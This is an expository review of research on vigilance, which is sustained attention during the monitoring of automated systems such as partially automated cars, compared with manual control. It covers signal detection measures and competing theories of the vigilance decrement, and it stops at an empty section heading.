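# Vigilance in Monitoring Automated Systems: What Sustained Watching Costs, Compared with Manual Control

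## What a monitoring task asks of a person

Vigilance, or sustained attention, means keeping attention on a source of information for a long time to detect rare, unpredictable events. Its systematic study began during the Second World War, when British radar observers searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a patrol went on. They were extensively trained and had every reason to do well. The psychologist Norman Mackworth found the same decline in the laboratory using the Clock Test, a simulated radar display.

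The problem persisted after the war because automation keeps creating jobs of this kind. When a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it often stays to watch for occasional failures. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter from the early 1990s, lists air traffic control, nuclear power plants, industrial quality control and the monitoring of patients' vital signs among the settings for such work. Drivers of partially automated cars and people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, now do it too. Research does not clearly show that watching is easier than doing the work by hand, partly because researchers have measured quite different ill effects of watching.

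### Steering a car and watching a car steer

In manual control, a person performs a task herself through continuous action. A driver steering on a motorway, for example, looks back and forth between the distant road and the stretch just in front of the car, and adjusts the wheel and pedals as she goes. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a tight cycle of perception and movement, in which the driver also relies on sound, touch and the felt position and motion of her body.

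The other driver has switched on a system that holds the lane and the speed. He has a monitoring task, or supervisory task, which means watching a system that runs itself and stepping in when it fails. On a quiet road he may do nothing with his hands or feet for many minutes. He also gets less feedback, since, as Merat and colleagues note, a driver has a poorer range of sensory cues under automated control. If the steering driver's attention wanders, her car soon begins to drift, which can bring her attention back, but the watching driver's car stays in its lane and gives him no sign that he has stopped monitoring.

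The events the driver must catch are rare, because nobody would use a system that failed often. The driver also does not know when or where on the road the next one will appear. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that both kinds of uncertainty make detection worse. In laboratory tasks where something to inspect appears at regular intervals, observers can rest in between. When the intervals are irregular, they cannot rest, and their performance drops.

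The watching driver must still be ready to intervene, possibly within a second or two and after a long period of doing nothing. On the night of February 24, 2024, for example, a Honda was stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The driver of a Chevrolet avoided it with a quick lane change. A Ford was following the Chevrolet at about 75 mph in hands-free automated mode, and its driver neither braked nor steered. The Ford hit the Honda, whose driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) that Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for stationary vehicles, because the company was concerned about false alarms and needless braking. At those speeds, the design left the driver largely to avoid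 a stopped vehicle without the system's help.

In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford driver was mostly looking at the car's central screen, and his glances at the road totaled at most 0.4 seconds. The NTSB attributed his distraction to overreliance on the automation, so the crash is not evidence that watching wears people out. Human factors researchers use a related term, automation complacency, for checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. A person can be complacent while fresh and rested, so complacency should be distinguished from any decline that comes with time on watch.

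Merat and colleagues call a driver "in the loop" if he controls the car and monitors the situation, "on the loop" if he monitors without controlling, and "out of the loop" if he does not monitor, whether or not his hands are on the wheel. The last category matters for any comparison with automated driving, because manual control does not guarantee attention. Earlier studies have found that vigilance declines during long manual drives as well. Manual driving also involves watching the road, and automation removes the physical control that went with it.

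Most driving research in this field concerns partially automated driving, which is level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale of the engineering body SAE International. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch constantly and be ready to take over at any time. The US road safety agency NHTSA summarizes this as "You Drive, You Monitor". According to SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the levels describe the role that the design assigns to a person, so someone who neglects to monitor still has the role of driver.

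### Capacity, workload and two ways to measure them

Discussions of the demands of watching usually start from attentional resources, the limited processing capacity that tasks are thought to use. Researchers infer this capacity from performance, from what people report, or from signals in the body and brain, because nobody observes it directly. Merat and colleagues use "resources" more loosely to include eyes, hands and well-practiced routines, so an experienced driver can use resources without effort. Arguments about whether watching depletes people's resources use the narrower sense of limited capacity.

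Mental workload is the demand of a task relative to the capacity available to meet it, so the same stretch of road can impose a higher workload on a tired driver than on a rested one. Underload is demand so low or monotonous that attention and performance suffer. Passive fatigue is the tiredness and disengagement that come from long monitoring with little to do. Theories of why detection declines divide roughly over whether watching overloads people or underloads them.

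The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire used throughout the research, measures how demanding a task seemed to the person who did it. Sandra Hart developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Just after doing a task, people rate its mental, physical and temporal demand, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also weight the six scales by importance to give one overall score.

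The detection response task (DRT) measures performance instead. In the procedure described in *Detection-Response Task* (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018), the driver sees a light, feels a vibration or hears a tone every 3 to 5 seconds, and presses a button attached to a finger. Researchers usually take slower presses and more missed signals as a sign that the main task leaves less spare capacity. The DRT can itself affect driving. In one of Stojmenova and Sodnik's experiments, drivers held their speed less steadily while responding to some versions of it.

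The detection response task (DRT) is a probe that researchers add to another task, such as watching an automated car, to estimate how much attention that task takes. It involves detecting signals, but it is not a vigilance task in the sense used here, because its signals come many times a minute and are meant to be easy to notice.

### Two reasons for missing a signal

The basic finding in this field is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer signals, or respond to them more slowly, as time on a monitoring task goes on. In an experiment by Mishler and Chen, reported in *Boring but Demanding*, 117 volunteers watched a 45-minute video of a simulated drive in a partially automated car. Of the 1,350 oncoming vehicles, 68, or about one in twenty, crossed the centerline. These crossings were the signals, and the volunteers had to press a key whenever they saw one. The event rate,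 which is the number of signals and non-signals an observer must inspect per minute, was about 30. From the first quarter of the signals to the last, the detection rate fell from 98.7% to 93.8%, and the average response time rose from about 1.03 to 1.11 seconds.

A falling detection rate does not by itself tell us what has happened to the observer. Someone who reports a signal that is really there scores a hit, and someone who reports a signal when there is none makes a false alarm. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, combines the two rates to separate how well a person can tell signals from non-signals (sensitivity, written d′) from how much evidence the person wants before reporting one (the response criterion, written c). The formulas are short:

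d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A rate of 50% gives zero, 90% gives 1.282 and 5% gives −1.645.

Suppose an observer inspects 100 signals and 1,000 non-signals early in a session, catches 90 of the signals and raises 50 false alarms. Sensitivity is 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93, and the criterion is about 0.18. Later in the session, the observer catches 75 of the next 100 signals. We need the later false-alarm rate to tell whether sensitivity fell, the criterion rose, or both.

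| Point in the session | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Late, false alarms unchanged | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| Late, fewer false alarms | 75% | 1.2% | 2.93 | 0.79 |

If the observer still raises 50 false alarms, sensitivity has fallen to about 2.32, meaning that signals and non-signals have become harder to tell apart. If false alarms have dropped to 12 with the same number of misses, sensitivity is unchanged and the observer has become more reluctant to report anything.

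In the middle row, c also rises, even though the observer demands exactly as much evidence as before. This is because c is measured from the midpoint between the average non-signal and the average signal, and that midpoint moves when the two become harder to tell apart. A rise in c is therefore good evidence of growing caution only when false alarms also fall.

Results from real experiments are seldom as clean as the table. Mishler and Chen used two related measures that do not assume bell-shaped distributions, A′ for sensitivity and B″D for the criterion. Sensitivity fell and the criterion rose, and they concluded that the volunteers had both lost some ability to discriminate and become more disengaged. But false alarms did not change significantly over the session. When false alarms stay flat, a falling hit rate raises B″D by arithmetic alone, so the rise is weaker evidence of a separate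 change in caution than it might seem.

An observer who learns that signals are rarer than expected has good reason to want more evidence before reporting one, so growing caution is not necessarily a failure of attention. Mishler and Chen's volunteers saw three hazards a minute in practice but about 1.7 a minute in the main session, which could explain part of the rise in their criterion. The researchers doubt that it explains all of it, because the criterion rose less in a group that had to answer an occasional general-knowledge question during the drive.

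This analysis is also limited in practice because it needs a count of non-signals, such as the oncoming cars that stayed in their lane. On a real road, the driver watches a continuous scene in which nobody can count the non-signals. In such settings, researchers often have to rely on detections and response times.

### Three questions about cost

Much of the confusion about whether monitoring is costly comes from treating three questions as one.

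Researchers can test whether detection gets worse over time by comparing each person's hit rates and response times at the start and end of a session. Mishler and Chen's volunteers missed more hazards late in the drive, but the experiment had no group that steered by hand, so it cannot show whether manual drivers would have missed fewer. Testing that requires an experiment in which monitors and manual drivers face the same events.

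A vigilance decrement does not show whether watching uses up capacity. People may miss signals because their minds have drifted, even though they have plenty of capacity left. They may also keep their detection rate steady by working harder, in which case the hit rate does not reflect the extra effort. Secondary tasks such as the DRT are meant to measure this demand, but their results are hard to interpret under automation. Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, points out that both overload and underload slow people's responses. He and his coauthors found slower responses in partially automated cars on real roads and took them as a sign of lower workload and vigilance, while other researchers have taken the same pattern as a sign of higher workload. Biondi recommends collecting ratings or physiological measures alongside the DRT, since response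 times alone cannot show whether workload is high or low.

*Does watching feel hard?* Researchers usually measure this with the NASA-TLX questionnaire. The result can differ from the answers to the other two questions because people can find a task unpleasant while still having capacity to spare, and they can get worse at a task without noticing. Mishler and Chen gave the questionnaire once, after the drive, so their scores reflect the whole session and can't show whether the work became harder over time. The overall score also combines different kinds of demand. A driver who steers for an hour might rate physical demand high, and one who watches for an hour might rate frustration high, yet their totals could be the same.

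## Theories of why watching is costly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but can automate only the parts they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. People are poorly suited to this work because they are bad at watching for rare events, their manual skills fade without practice, and after a long quiet spell they may not know the state of the system well enough to step in. Researchers still cite the paper as the classic case against leaving people to watch machines.

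The part about designers holds up well. For example, Ford's cruise control left drivers to deal with stopped vehicles when travelling at high speed, a case the engineers had found hard to automate.

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that Mackworth's observers lost accuracy steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Their attention became less reliable but did not fail completely. Bainbridge therefore went too far in arguing from Mackworth's experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. The same review cites a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall over time.

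Fading skill is a separate problem from failing attention. A driver who watches the road attentively can still steer badly when he takes over because he is out of practice.

The weakest step in Bainbridge's argument is the comparison between watching and steering. She gave good reasons to think that people watch badly, but not that they watch worse than they steer, and vigilance also declines on long manual drives. Her conclusion requires a reason to think that watching affects people in a way that steering does not. Psychologists have proposed several, but they disagree about whether the problem is too much work or too little.

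### Why watching can take effort when little happens

A driver whose car is steering itself down a quiet road has to keep paying attention without outside prompts, because the car does not drift when he stops monitoring it.

He also has to keep a standard in memory. Some problems are visible at a glance, such as an oncoming car crossing the centerline. Others, such as a car running slightly closer to the edge of its lane than it did ten minutes ago, require him to compare what he sees with what he remembers. Matthews, Warm and Smith (2017), in *Task engagement and attentional resources*, measured the effect of having to make this comparison from memory. They showed 229 students 60 pairs of flickering lines a minute and asked them to report lines that were longer than usual. In one task, only one line of a target pair was longer, so the students could compare it with its neighbor. In the other,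 both lines were longer, so the students had to compare them with the previous pair. The students detected fewer targets when they had to rely on memory.

The driver also cannot predict when the next signal will come, so he has no safe moment to rest. *Individual differences in brain attention networks* links the harm from irregular timing to the brain's alerting system, which has to keep the observer ready for an unknown length of time.

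A driver monitoring an automated car also has to keep setting aside thoughts of weekend plans or worries about work, which are often more interesting than an empty road. A driver who is steering has such thoughts too, but the movement of the car gives her regular prompts, and steering already occupies part of her attention.

These demands explain how watching can be work. Whether the work wears people out is a further question.

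### Too little to do

Arousal theory attributes the vigilance decrement, the decline in performance during sustained watching, to falling arousal. Arousal is a person's general state of wakefulness and readiness to react. It drops during a monotonous task, and the person then responds more weakly to the events that matter. Mackworth reported in 1950 that amphetamine reduced the decrement. Other species show a similar pattern. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes experiments in which jumping spiders responded less and less as a task went on, and caffeine reduced the decline.

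The evidence in people is less clear. Most of the students in Matthews and colleagues' study drank tea containing up to 100 mg of caffeine before the line task, and the dose had no overall effect on their hit rate or on how fast it fell. Heart rate and skin conductance, two traditional measures of arousal, do not reliably track vigilance either.

*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) describes a more specific mechanism involving the locus coeruleus, a small structure in the brainstem that supplies almost all the norepinephrine in the brain's outer layer. When its baseline activity is moderate, it fires in clear bursts at relevant events, which helps a person tell them from irrelevant ones. When the baseline is too low or too high, this distinction weakens and the person is easily distracted. The paper cites an experiment by Körber and colleagues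 in which people monitored an automated car in a simulator. Their pupils, whose size tracks locus coeruleus activity, shrank over the drive. By the end they reported more mind-wandering and tended to respond more slowly to occasional sounds.

According to arousal theory, steering should help on a dull road because it keeps the driver active, but it could hurt in heavy traffic, where the driver may already be too aroused. Because both too little and too much arousal can impair performance, the theory can fit almost any result unless researchers measure arousal separately.

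Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues proposed in the 1990s that monotony makes people mindless. In their task, people press a key for every item except a rare one. People often press for the rare item too, which suggests that they are responding out of routine. Jonathan Smallwood and others argue that attention turns inward, to thoughts unrelated to the task.

The mind-wandering theory fits a driver who is only watching better than the theory of mindless button-pressing does, because he makes no repeated response that could become automatic. Hemmerich and colleagues cite findings that people report more off-task thought as a vigilance task goes on, and that making a task more varied or engaging can improve performance. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) cites a study in which people reported more mind-wandering after partially automated driving than after manual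 driving. Such reports link mind-wandering to poor detection but don't establish that it is the cause, since a person may also start to daydream after he has given up on the task.

These theories predict that taking manual control reduces the decline. The benefit may be small for an experienced driver, who can steer along an empty road by habit while thinking about something else.

### Too much to do

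Resource theory starts from the opposite assumption, that vigilance is hard work. Roy Davies and Raja Parasuraman laid its foundations in a 1982 book, and Joel Warm, William Helton and others developed it. The observer has to keep telling signals from non-signals without a break, which uses up attentional resources faster than they recover. As these resources run down, the observer gets worse at the task.

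Supporters usually state the theory in words, but a simple equation captures the idea:

dR/dt = r(1 − R) − u

Here R is the share of resources still available, starting at 1; u is the rate at which the task uses them; and r sets how quickly they recover. If u is 0.02 per minute and r is 0.05, resources fall toward 60%, with more than three quarters of the loss in the first half hour. This resembles Mackworth's curve. Hemmerich and colleagues note that group averages often follow this kind of curve, although individuals' results seldom do.

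In this equation, a harder task raises u and complete rest sets it to zero. Watching and steering each have their own u, and resource theory cannot predict which is more demanding until researchers know which value is larger. On the simplest reading, steering should be more demanding, since a manual driver has to both watch the road and control the car. Watching could be more demanding only if the extra capacity needed to hold attention without prompts exceeds the extra capacity needed to steer.

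Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested the theory by interrupting a watching task. In the larger of their two experiments, 521 students watched small ovals flash up 50 times a minute and pressed a key whenever one appeared slightly farther from the center of the screen than usual. After about three and a half minutes, some students rested for about 105 seconds while the screen showed how much time was left. Others spent that time remembering letters, remembering the positions of dots, or watching for a target letter, and some carried on with the ovals. Everyone then did the oval task again.

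If watching for ovals depletes particular resources, a rest should help most and carrying on should help least. Remembering letters should come second, because it requires neither spatial memory nor vigilance. The dots share a need for spatial memory with the ovals, and the target letter shares a need for vigilance, so these two should fall in between, in either order. The results fit this prediction for both sensitivity and response times:

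| Activity during the interruption | Change in sensitivity (A′) | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | +0.053 | −12 ms |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | +4 ms |
| Watching for a target letter | +0.004 | +25 ms |
| Remembering dot positions | −0.011 | +18 ms |
| Carrying on | −0.043 | +41 ms |

The test was easier to pass than Helton and Russell's calculation suggests. They put the probability of a match by chance at 1.7%, because five conditions can fall in 120 orders and their theory allows two. But most theories would predict that a rest comes first and carrying on comes last. With those two places fixed, only six orders remain, and two of them match, so chance would succeed one time in three. As Helton and Russell acknowledge, the results also do not show whether the activities differed in the kind of resource they used or only in how demanding they were.

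A theory based purely on boredom still has difficulty explaining the benefit of rest, because looking at a countdown seems unlikely to be more stimulating than a memory game. But the students inspected 50 ovals a minute, whereas a driver may watch an automated car for hours before it fails, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether resources run down at that slower pace.

Evidence is mixed on whether performance declines more over time in harder tasks, as resource theory predicts. Several studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review found that it does. The students Matthews and colleagues tested did worse from the start when they had to rely on memory, but their hit rate did not fall significantly faster than in the easier version. An earlier pooled analysis that Matthews and colleagues cite did find especially large declines when a task combined this kind of memory load with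 a high event rate.

### The circularity objection

The main objection to resource theory is that it can become circular. If the only evidence that resources have run down is that detection got worse, the loss of resources cannot explain the decline. Similarly, choosing u and r in the equation to match the hit rates only describes those rates. The psychologist David Navon made this kind of criticism in 1984, when he asked whether resources were a "theoretical soup stone", after the folk tale in which a stone gets credit for the flavor that other ingredients give a soup.

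Supporters reply that they can measure resources independently. In some vigilance tasks, for example, blood flow in the brain declines along with detection. Matthews and colleagues favor task engagement, a questionnaire measure that combines energy, motivation and concentration. In their second experiment, 204 people did a vigilance task on two days, and 96 of them had a common cold on the second day. The colds lowered both engagement and vigilance. In the researchers' statistical model, the loss of engagement accounted for the whole effect on vigilance but did not account for the effect on simple reaction time.

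This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, because the questionnaire does not depend on the hit rate, but it does not show that engagement measures a resource. A person who has lost interest in the task will also report low motivation and poor concentration, so theories based on motivation predict the same result. Another difficulty is that, in the line task, engagement influenced detection when the students could compare two lines side by side, but not in the harder version that relied on memory, where a shortage of resources should have mattered at least as much.

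Resources are also unlikely to be fuel in any simple sense. Chong and Baldwin note that the brain uses energy at a nearly constant rate whether a person is working on a task or resting, and that tasks change local blood flow by 5% or less. They suggest that hard mental work causes fatigue because connections between neurons build up while a person is awake, and sleep then scales them back. Others have proposed that the brain draws on stores of glycogen, a form of sugar, when a task seems worth the energy. Hemmerich and colleagues caution that researchers have not yet shown that glucose or glycogen causes changes in vigilance.

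### Control and the pull of other thoughts

*A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (Thomson, Besner and Smilek, 2015) keeps the idea that attention draws on limited resources, but proposes that their total stays constant instead of running down. In this account, the mind wanders by default, and a person needs executive control, the ability to direct attention according to a goal, to keep resources on a task. This control weakens over time, so more resources drift to unrelated thoughts.

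The theory can explain why performance may suffer more on harder tasks even though people daydream more during easy ones. If one task needs 80% of a person's resources and another needs 30%, daydreams harm performance on the first once they take more than 20%, but on the second only once they take more than 70%.

The theory does not fully explain why control weakens if no resource runs out. Thomson and his coauthors suggest that people adopt less effortful strategies as they learn how rare the signals are. Hemmerich and colleagues call this explanation "somewhat abstract and theoretical". They cite one study in which vigilance and executive control declined together, although the correlation was small, and another in which control did not decline.

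On this account, manual control should reduce the decline because the car's movements keep reminding the driver of her goal. Some related laboratory evidence comes from *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026), which found that giving people periodic feedback on their performance reduced the decline by an amount that depended on their cognitive ability. But a score is different from the feel of a drifting car, and it may work by making people care more about the result.

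Robert Kurzban and colleagues put such motives at the center of their 2013 opportunity cost theory. A person can do only a few things at once, so attending to one task means giving up others. Kurzban's group interprets the feeling of effort as a signal that something else might be a better use of the mind. *Inattention over time-on-task* explains that the value of continuing a task usually falls over time while the value of the alternatives rises, and that boredom signals this shift.

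A rough calculation shows why attention is worth less when automation is more reliable. Suppose the system fails with probability p in any given minute, a missed failure does harm L, and attention raises the chance of catching a failure by g. A minute of attention is then worth p × g × L. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one highly automated vehicle whose drivers had to step in only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 mph, the midpoint of that range is about once every 200 minutes. If attention raises the chance of a catch from 50% to 95%, each minute of it is worth 0.45 × L ÷ 200, or about 0.2% of the harm from a missed failure. If engineers halve the failure rate, a minute of attention is worth half as much, even though each failure is as dangerous as before.

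A driver who relaxes somewhat as the system improves is therefore complacent only if his attention falls below what the failure rate and the possible harm justify. On a motorway, that standard leaves little room to relax. *Attention when you need* (2025) treats the same trade-off formally. In its model, attention carries a penalty, and giving a task less than full attention can be the best policy overall. The best pattern of attention depends mainly on how steeply the penalty rises with more attention, and on whether the observer relies on prior expectations or on fresh observations between looks.

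Experiments with rewards have tested the theory more directly. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* followed earlier work by the same researchers, who had paid people in small increments and found that the decline persisted. That result seemed to support depletion, but people paid in small increments have less left to gain near the end. In the later study, the opportunity cost was held constant throughout the task, and people could overcome the usual decline, though they did so consistently only once they had enough practice. Depletion alone cannot easily explain this, since people should have run short of resources whatever the reward. A supporter of resource theory could answer that people keep a reserve, and Hemmerich and colleagues do cite a finding that rewards help only briefly.

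The theory predicts that manual control helps to the extent that drivers find it worthwhile. Steering can become tedious too. Chong and Baldwin describe an experiment in which a game rewarded manual drivers for driving well. The rewards delayed fatigue and reduced unintended lane crossings, so motivation matters even when a person is actively driving.

### Shrinking capacity and two kinds of fatigue

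In their malleable attentional resources theory, Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that a person's attentional capacity changes with demand, shrinking when the workload is very low. Young and Birrell explain in *Task pre-loading* that a sudden rise in workload can then exceed a person's capacity even if he could normally have coped with it. For example, if an emergency takes 80 units of capacity, a driver who normally has 100 could handle it while steering, but not after a quiet automated drive has shrunk his capacity to 60.

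According to this theory, the harm from monitoring appears when the driver has to take over. He may find watching easy and see the problem in time, yet still respond poorly. Resource theory implies that the driver should have less to do, because watching drains his resources, whereas this theory implies that he should have more to do before he is needed, because idleness shrinks them. This is the idea behind Young and Birrell's "task pre-loading". But researchers have to infer capacity here too. A slow takeover could mean that capacity had shrunk, that the driver was thinking about something else, or that he took a moment to work out what was happening.

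In 2001 Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock distinguished between passive and active fatigue. Passive fatigue comes from long monitoring, while active fatigue comes from prolonged, demanding control, such as steering for hours in gusty wind. Manual and automated driving can therefore both tire people, but in different ways and on different roads.

Researchers disagree on what happens in passive fatigue. Chong and Baldwin attribute it to low arousal. McWilliams and Ward attribute it to a task that demands too little but still drains attentional resources, which they reason are needed to stay focused on even a dull task. Both link the two kinds of fatigue to an upside-down U, in which people perform best at a moderate level of arousal or demand. One experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues cite found pronounced decrements under low and high mental load and none in between, but this result does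 not always replicate.

The upside-down U makes it doubtful that either watching or steering is better in general. Steering may bring a driver closer to the best level of demand on an empty motorway, while automation may do so in dense traffic by taking away some of the work.

### Turning the theories into models

These disputes last partly because the theories are loose. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement*, presented at the 2025 meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, starts from this problem. It describes resource depletion as the most popular explanation, but as qualitative and vague at best. A computational model has to specify what changes from minute to minute, so it can be tested in ways that a verbal theory cannot.

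*Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) represents the decline as a "Sisyphus random climb", in which a climber moves up step by step but can fall back to the start. The chance of a critical error changes as fatigue accumulates. The model can describe the shape of a decline, but a rising chance of error is compatible with depletion, boredom or mind-wandering. *A Structural Model of Attentional Effort Dynamics* (2025) instead relates changes in effort to what the observer believes about the situation, which is closer to the theories based on motivation.

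Models that separate the different ways of missing a signal are the most useful for choosing between theories. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* assumes that an attentive observer compares each stimulus with a standard, while an inattentive one guesses. Sensitivity, caution, lapses of attention and guessing can all change over time. In the fitted model, the decline came from growing caution, more lapses and a change in guessing. The model could explain the decline without a loss of sensitivity, which resource theorists have emphasized.

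Lapses can look like a loss of sensitivity. An observer who catches 90% of signals and raises false alarms on 5% of non-signals has a d′ of 2.93. Later she daydreams through a fifth of the session and reports nothing during that time, but performs as well as ever when she pays attention. Her hit rate falls to 72% and her false-alarm rate to 4%, so her measured d′ drops to about 2.33. A researcher who saw only these totals might conclude that she had become worse at telling signals from non-signals.

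Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many modern vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to measure sensitivity properly. If an observer makes almost no false alarms to begin with, growing caution can reduce her hits but can hardly reduce her false alarms, so she appears to lose sensitivity. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, defended resource theory against this argument. Klein and Feltmate accept that lapses and rare false alarms can create a false decline in sensitivity, but they consider it unwarranted to dismiss declines in sensitivity in every vigilance task.

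Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies, which suggests that much of the growing caution comes from people learning that signals are rarer than they first expected.

Klein and Feltmate expect several of these mechanisms to operate at once, in proportions that vary with the situation. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) likewise conclude in *Advances in vigilance research* that no single theory accounts for the decrement. The practical task is then to identify which mechanism dominates in a given job, and the theories' predictions differ enough to help.

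The effect of added tasks is especially useful for telling the theories apart, which is why Mishler and Chen asked some of their volunteers general-knowledge questions during the drive. The effect of rest is less useful, because most of the theories are consistent with rest helping. Few of the theorists wrote about steering, so the predictions about manual control below are inferred from the mechanisms they proposed.

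| Theory | Harder discriminations | Added tasks | Rest | Taking manual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | Help if they wake the observer up | Help up to a point | Helps if it is refreshing | Helps on a dull road |
| Mindlessness and mind-wandering | Help by holding attention | Help if they break the monotony | Helps by interrupting the routine | Helps, but less once steering is a habit |
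| Resource depletion | Speed up the decline | Speed it up, most of all if they use the same resources | Helps most | Helps only if steering uses fewer resources than watching |
| Resource control | Make drifting attention more harmful | Reduce daydreaming but take resources from watching | Helps if it restores control | Helps by giving regular prompts |
| Opportunity cost | Leave less room for daydreams, so cost more | Help if rewarding, hurt if tedious | Helps if the task then seems more worthwhile | Helps if the driver values steering |
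| Malleable resources | Keep capacity from shrinking | Keep capacity from shrinking, if moderate | Does not help if the person stays idle | Leaves more capacity for emergencies |
| Active and passive fatigue | Less passive fatigue, more active fatigue | Less passive fatigue, more active fatigue | Relieves active fatigue more than passive | Helps on a quiet road, may hurt on a demanding one |

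## Laboratory vigilance tasks: when detection declines

In a laboratory, researchers can make a signal fainter, add a second task or give people a rest while keeping everything else the same. This lets them test some of the predictions on which the theories differ. Much of the work derives from Mackworth's Clock Test, which he devised at the request of the Royal Air Force.

### Mackworth's clock

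Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a 6-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, advancing the same distance every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the person watching had to report. Shalev gives the number of skips as 12 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 in half an hour. At either rate, no more than about one movement in a hundred was a signal.

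A watch usually lasted two hours. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy dropped steeply at first, by about 10 percent over the first half-hour. In later studies, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

The overall miss rate varies much more from task to task. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate reproduce curves from three laboratories that all used about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. Teichner (1972) pooled 37 studies with simple signals and found that detection depended mainly on how well people could detect the signals to begin with. Many misses on a long watch therefore have little to do with its length.

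Mackworth also tried several ways of changing the result. A 30-minute break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Another group, who had to listen for a telephone message while watching the clock, did worse overall but improved sharply when the only message arrived after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. A third group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but this made no difference to their performance.

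No single theory fits all of these results well. Resource theory predicts that listening for a telephone would worsen detection, but not that a message would improve it, since the message gives the observer no rest. The improvement suggests that observers had unused capacity, as theories based on motivation or arousal would predict. But if motivation were enough to improve detection, the danger zone should have helped too. The call may have worked partly because it broke the monotony. In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection.

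### What makes the decline steeper

Event rate has one of the strongest effects. People detect fewer signals when they have to inspect more events per minute, and their performance usually declines faster. Probability could explain part of this. If signals stay at one a minute while the number of events doubles, each event is half as likely to be a signal, so observers have reason to be more cautious about reporting one. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that faster rates still impaired performance when researchers increased signals in proportion to events. Resource theory explains this well, because each event takes some processing and a faster stream leaves less time to recover.

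Another important feature is whether the observer has to rely on memory, as in the harder version of Matthews and colleagues' line task. In a simultaneous task, everything needed to identify a signal is in view. For example, the observer might look for a pair of lights in which one is dimmer than the other. In a successive task, the observer must compare each event with a remembered standard, for example to notice that both lights are dimmer than before.

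Raja Parasuraman tested event rate and memory together in 1979. In his first experiment, which Klein and Feltmate describe, people listened for 45 minutes to sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute. In the simultaneous task, they listened for a tone inside a burst of noise. In the successive task, every sound was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one. Parasuraman kept the proportion of signals the same at both rates and asked people how confident they were about every sound, which gave him a better estimate of sensitivity than yes-or-no answers would have.

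Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, so people became more cautious. Sensitivity fell only in the fast successive task. In a second experiment, with flashing lights, sensitivity again fell only when people had to rely on memory.

These results favor resource theory, since the loss appeared where the demands were greatest. Klein and Feltmate suggest that habituation could also explain the first experiment. The brain may respond less and less to a repeated tone, and a slightly louder tone is very similar to the ones before it. Habituation fits the second experiment less well, because people saw the same pairs of lights in the successive task and in one of the simultaneous tasks, so it should have affected both.

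Faint signals also make performance less stable. Making a signal stronger improves detection throughout a watch and can flatten the decline. Making it longer also helps, up to a duration of about four seconds. In one experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, researchers made a series of sounds abruptly louder halfway through a session, and people detected more signals for the rest of it. This result does little to distinguish between the theories, because a louder sound is easier to process but may also make the listener more alert.

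People reliably detect fewer signals when they are uncertain where a signal will appear, and they tend to concentrate on the most likely places. It is less clear whether this uncertainty also makes detection decline more steeply over time. When Harry Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Jack Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. The extra sources may have made the task more interesting as well as harder, which would fit a theory that attributes the decline to underload.

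### The meta-analysis by See and colleagues

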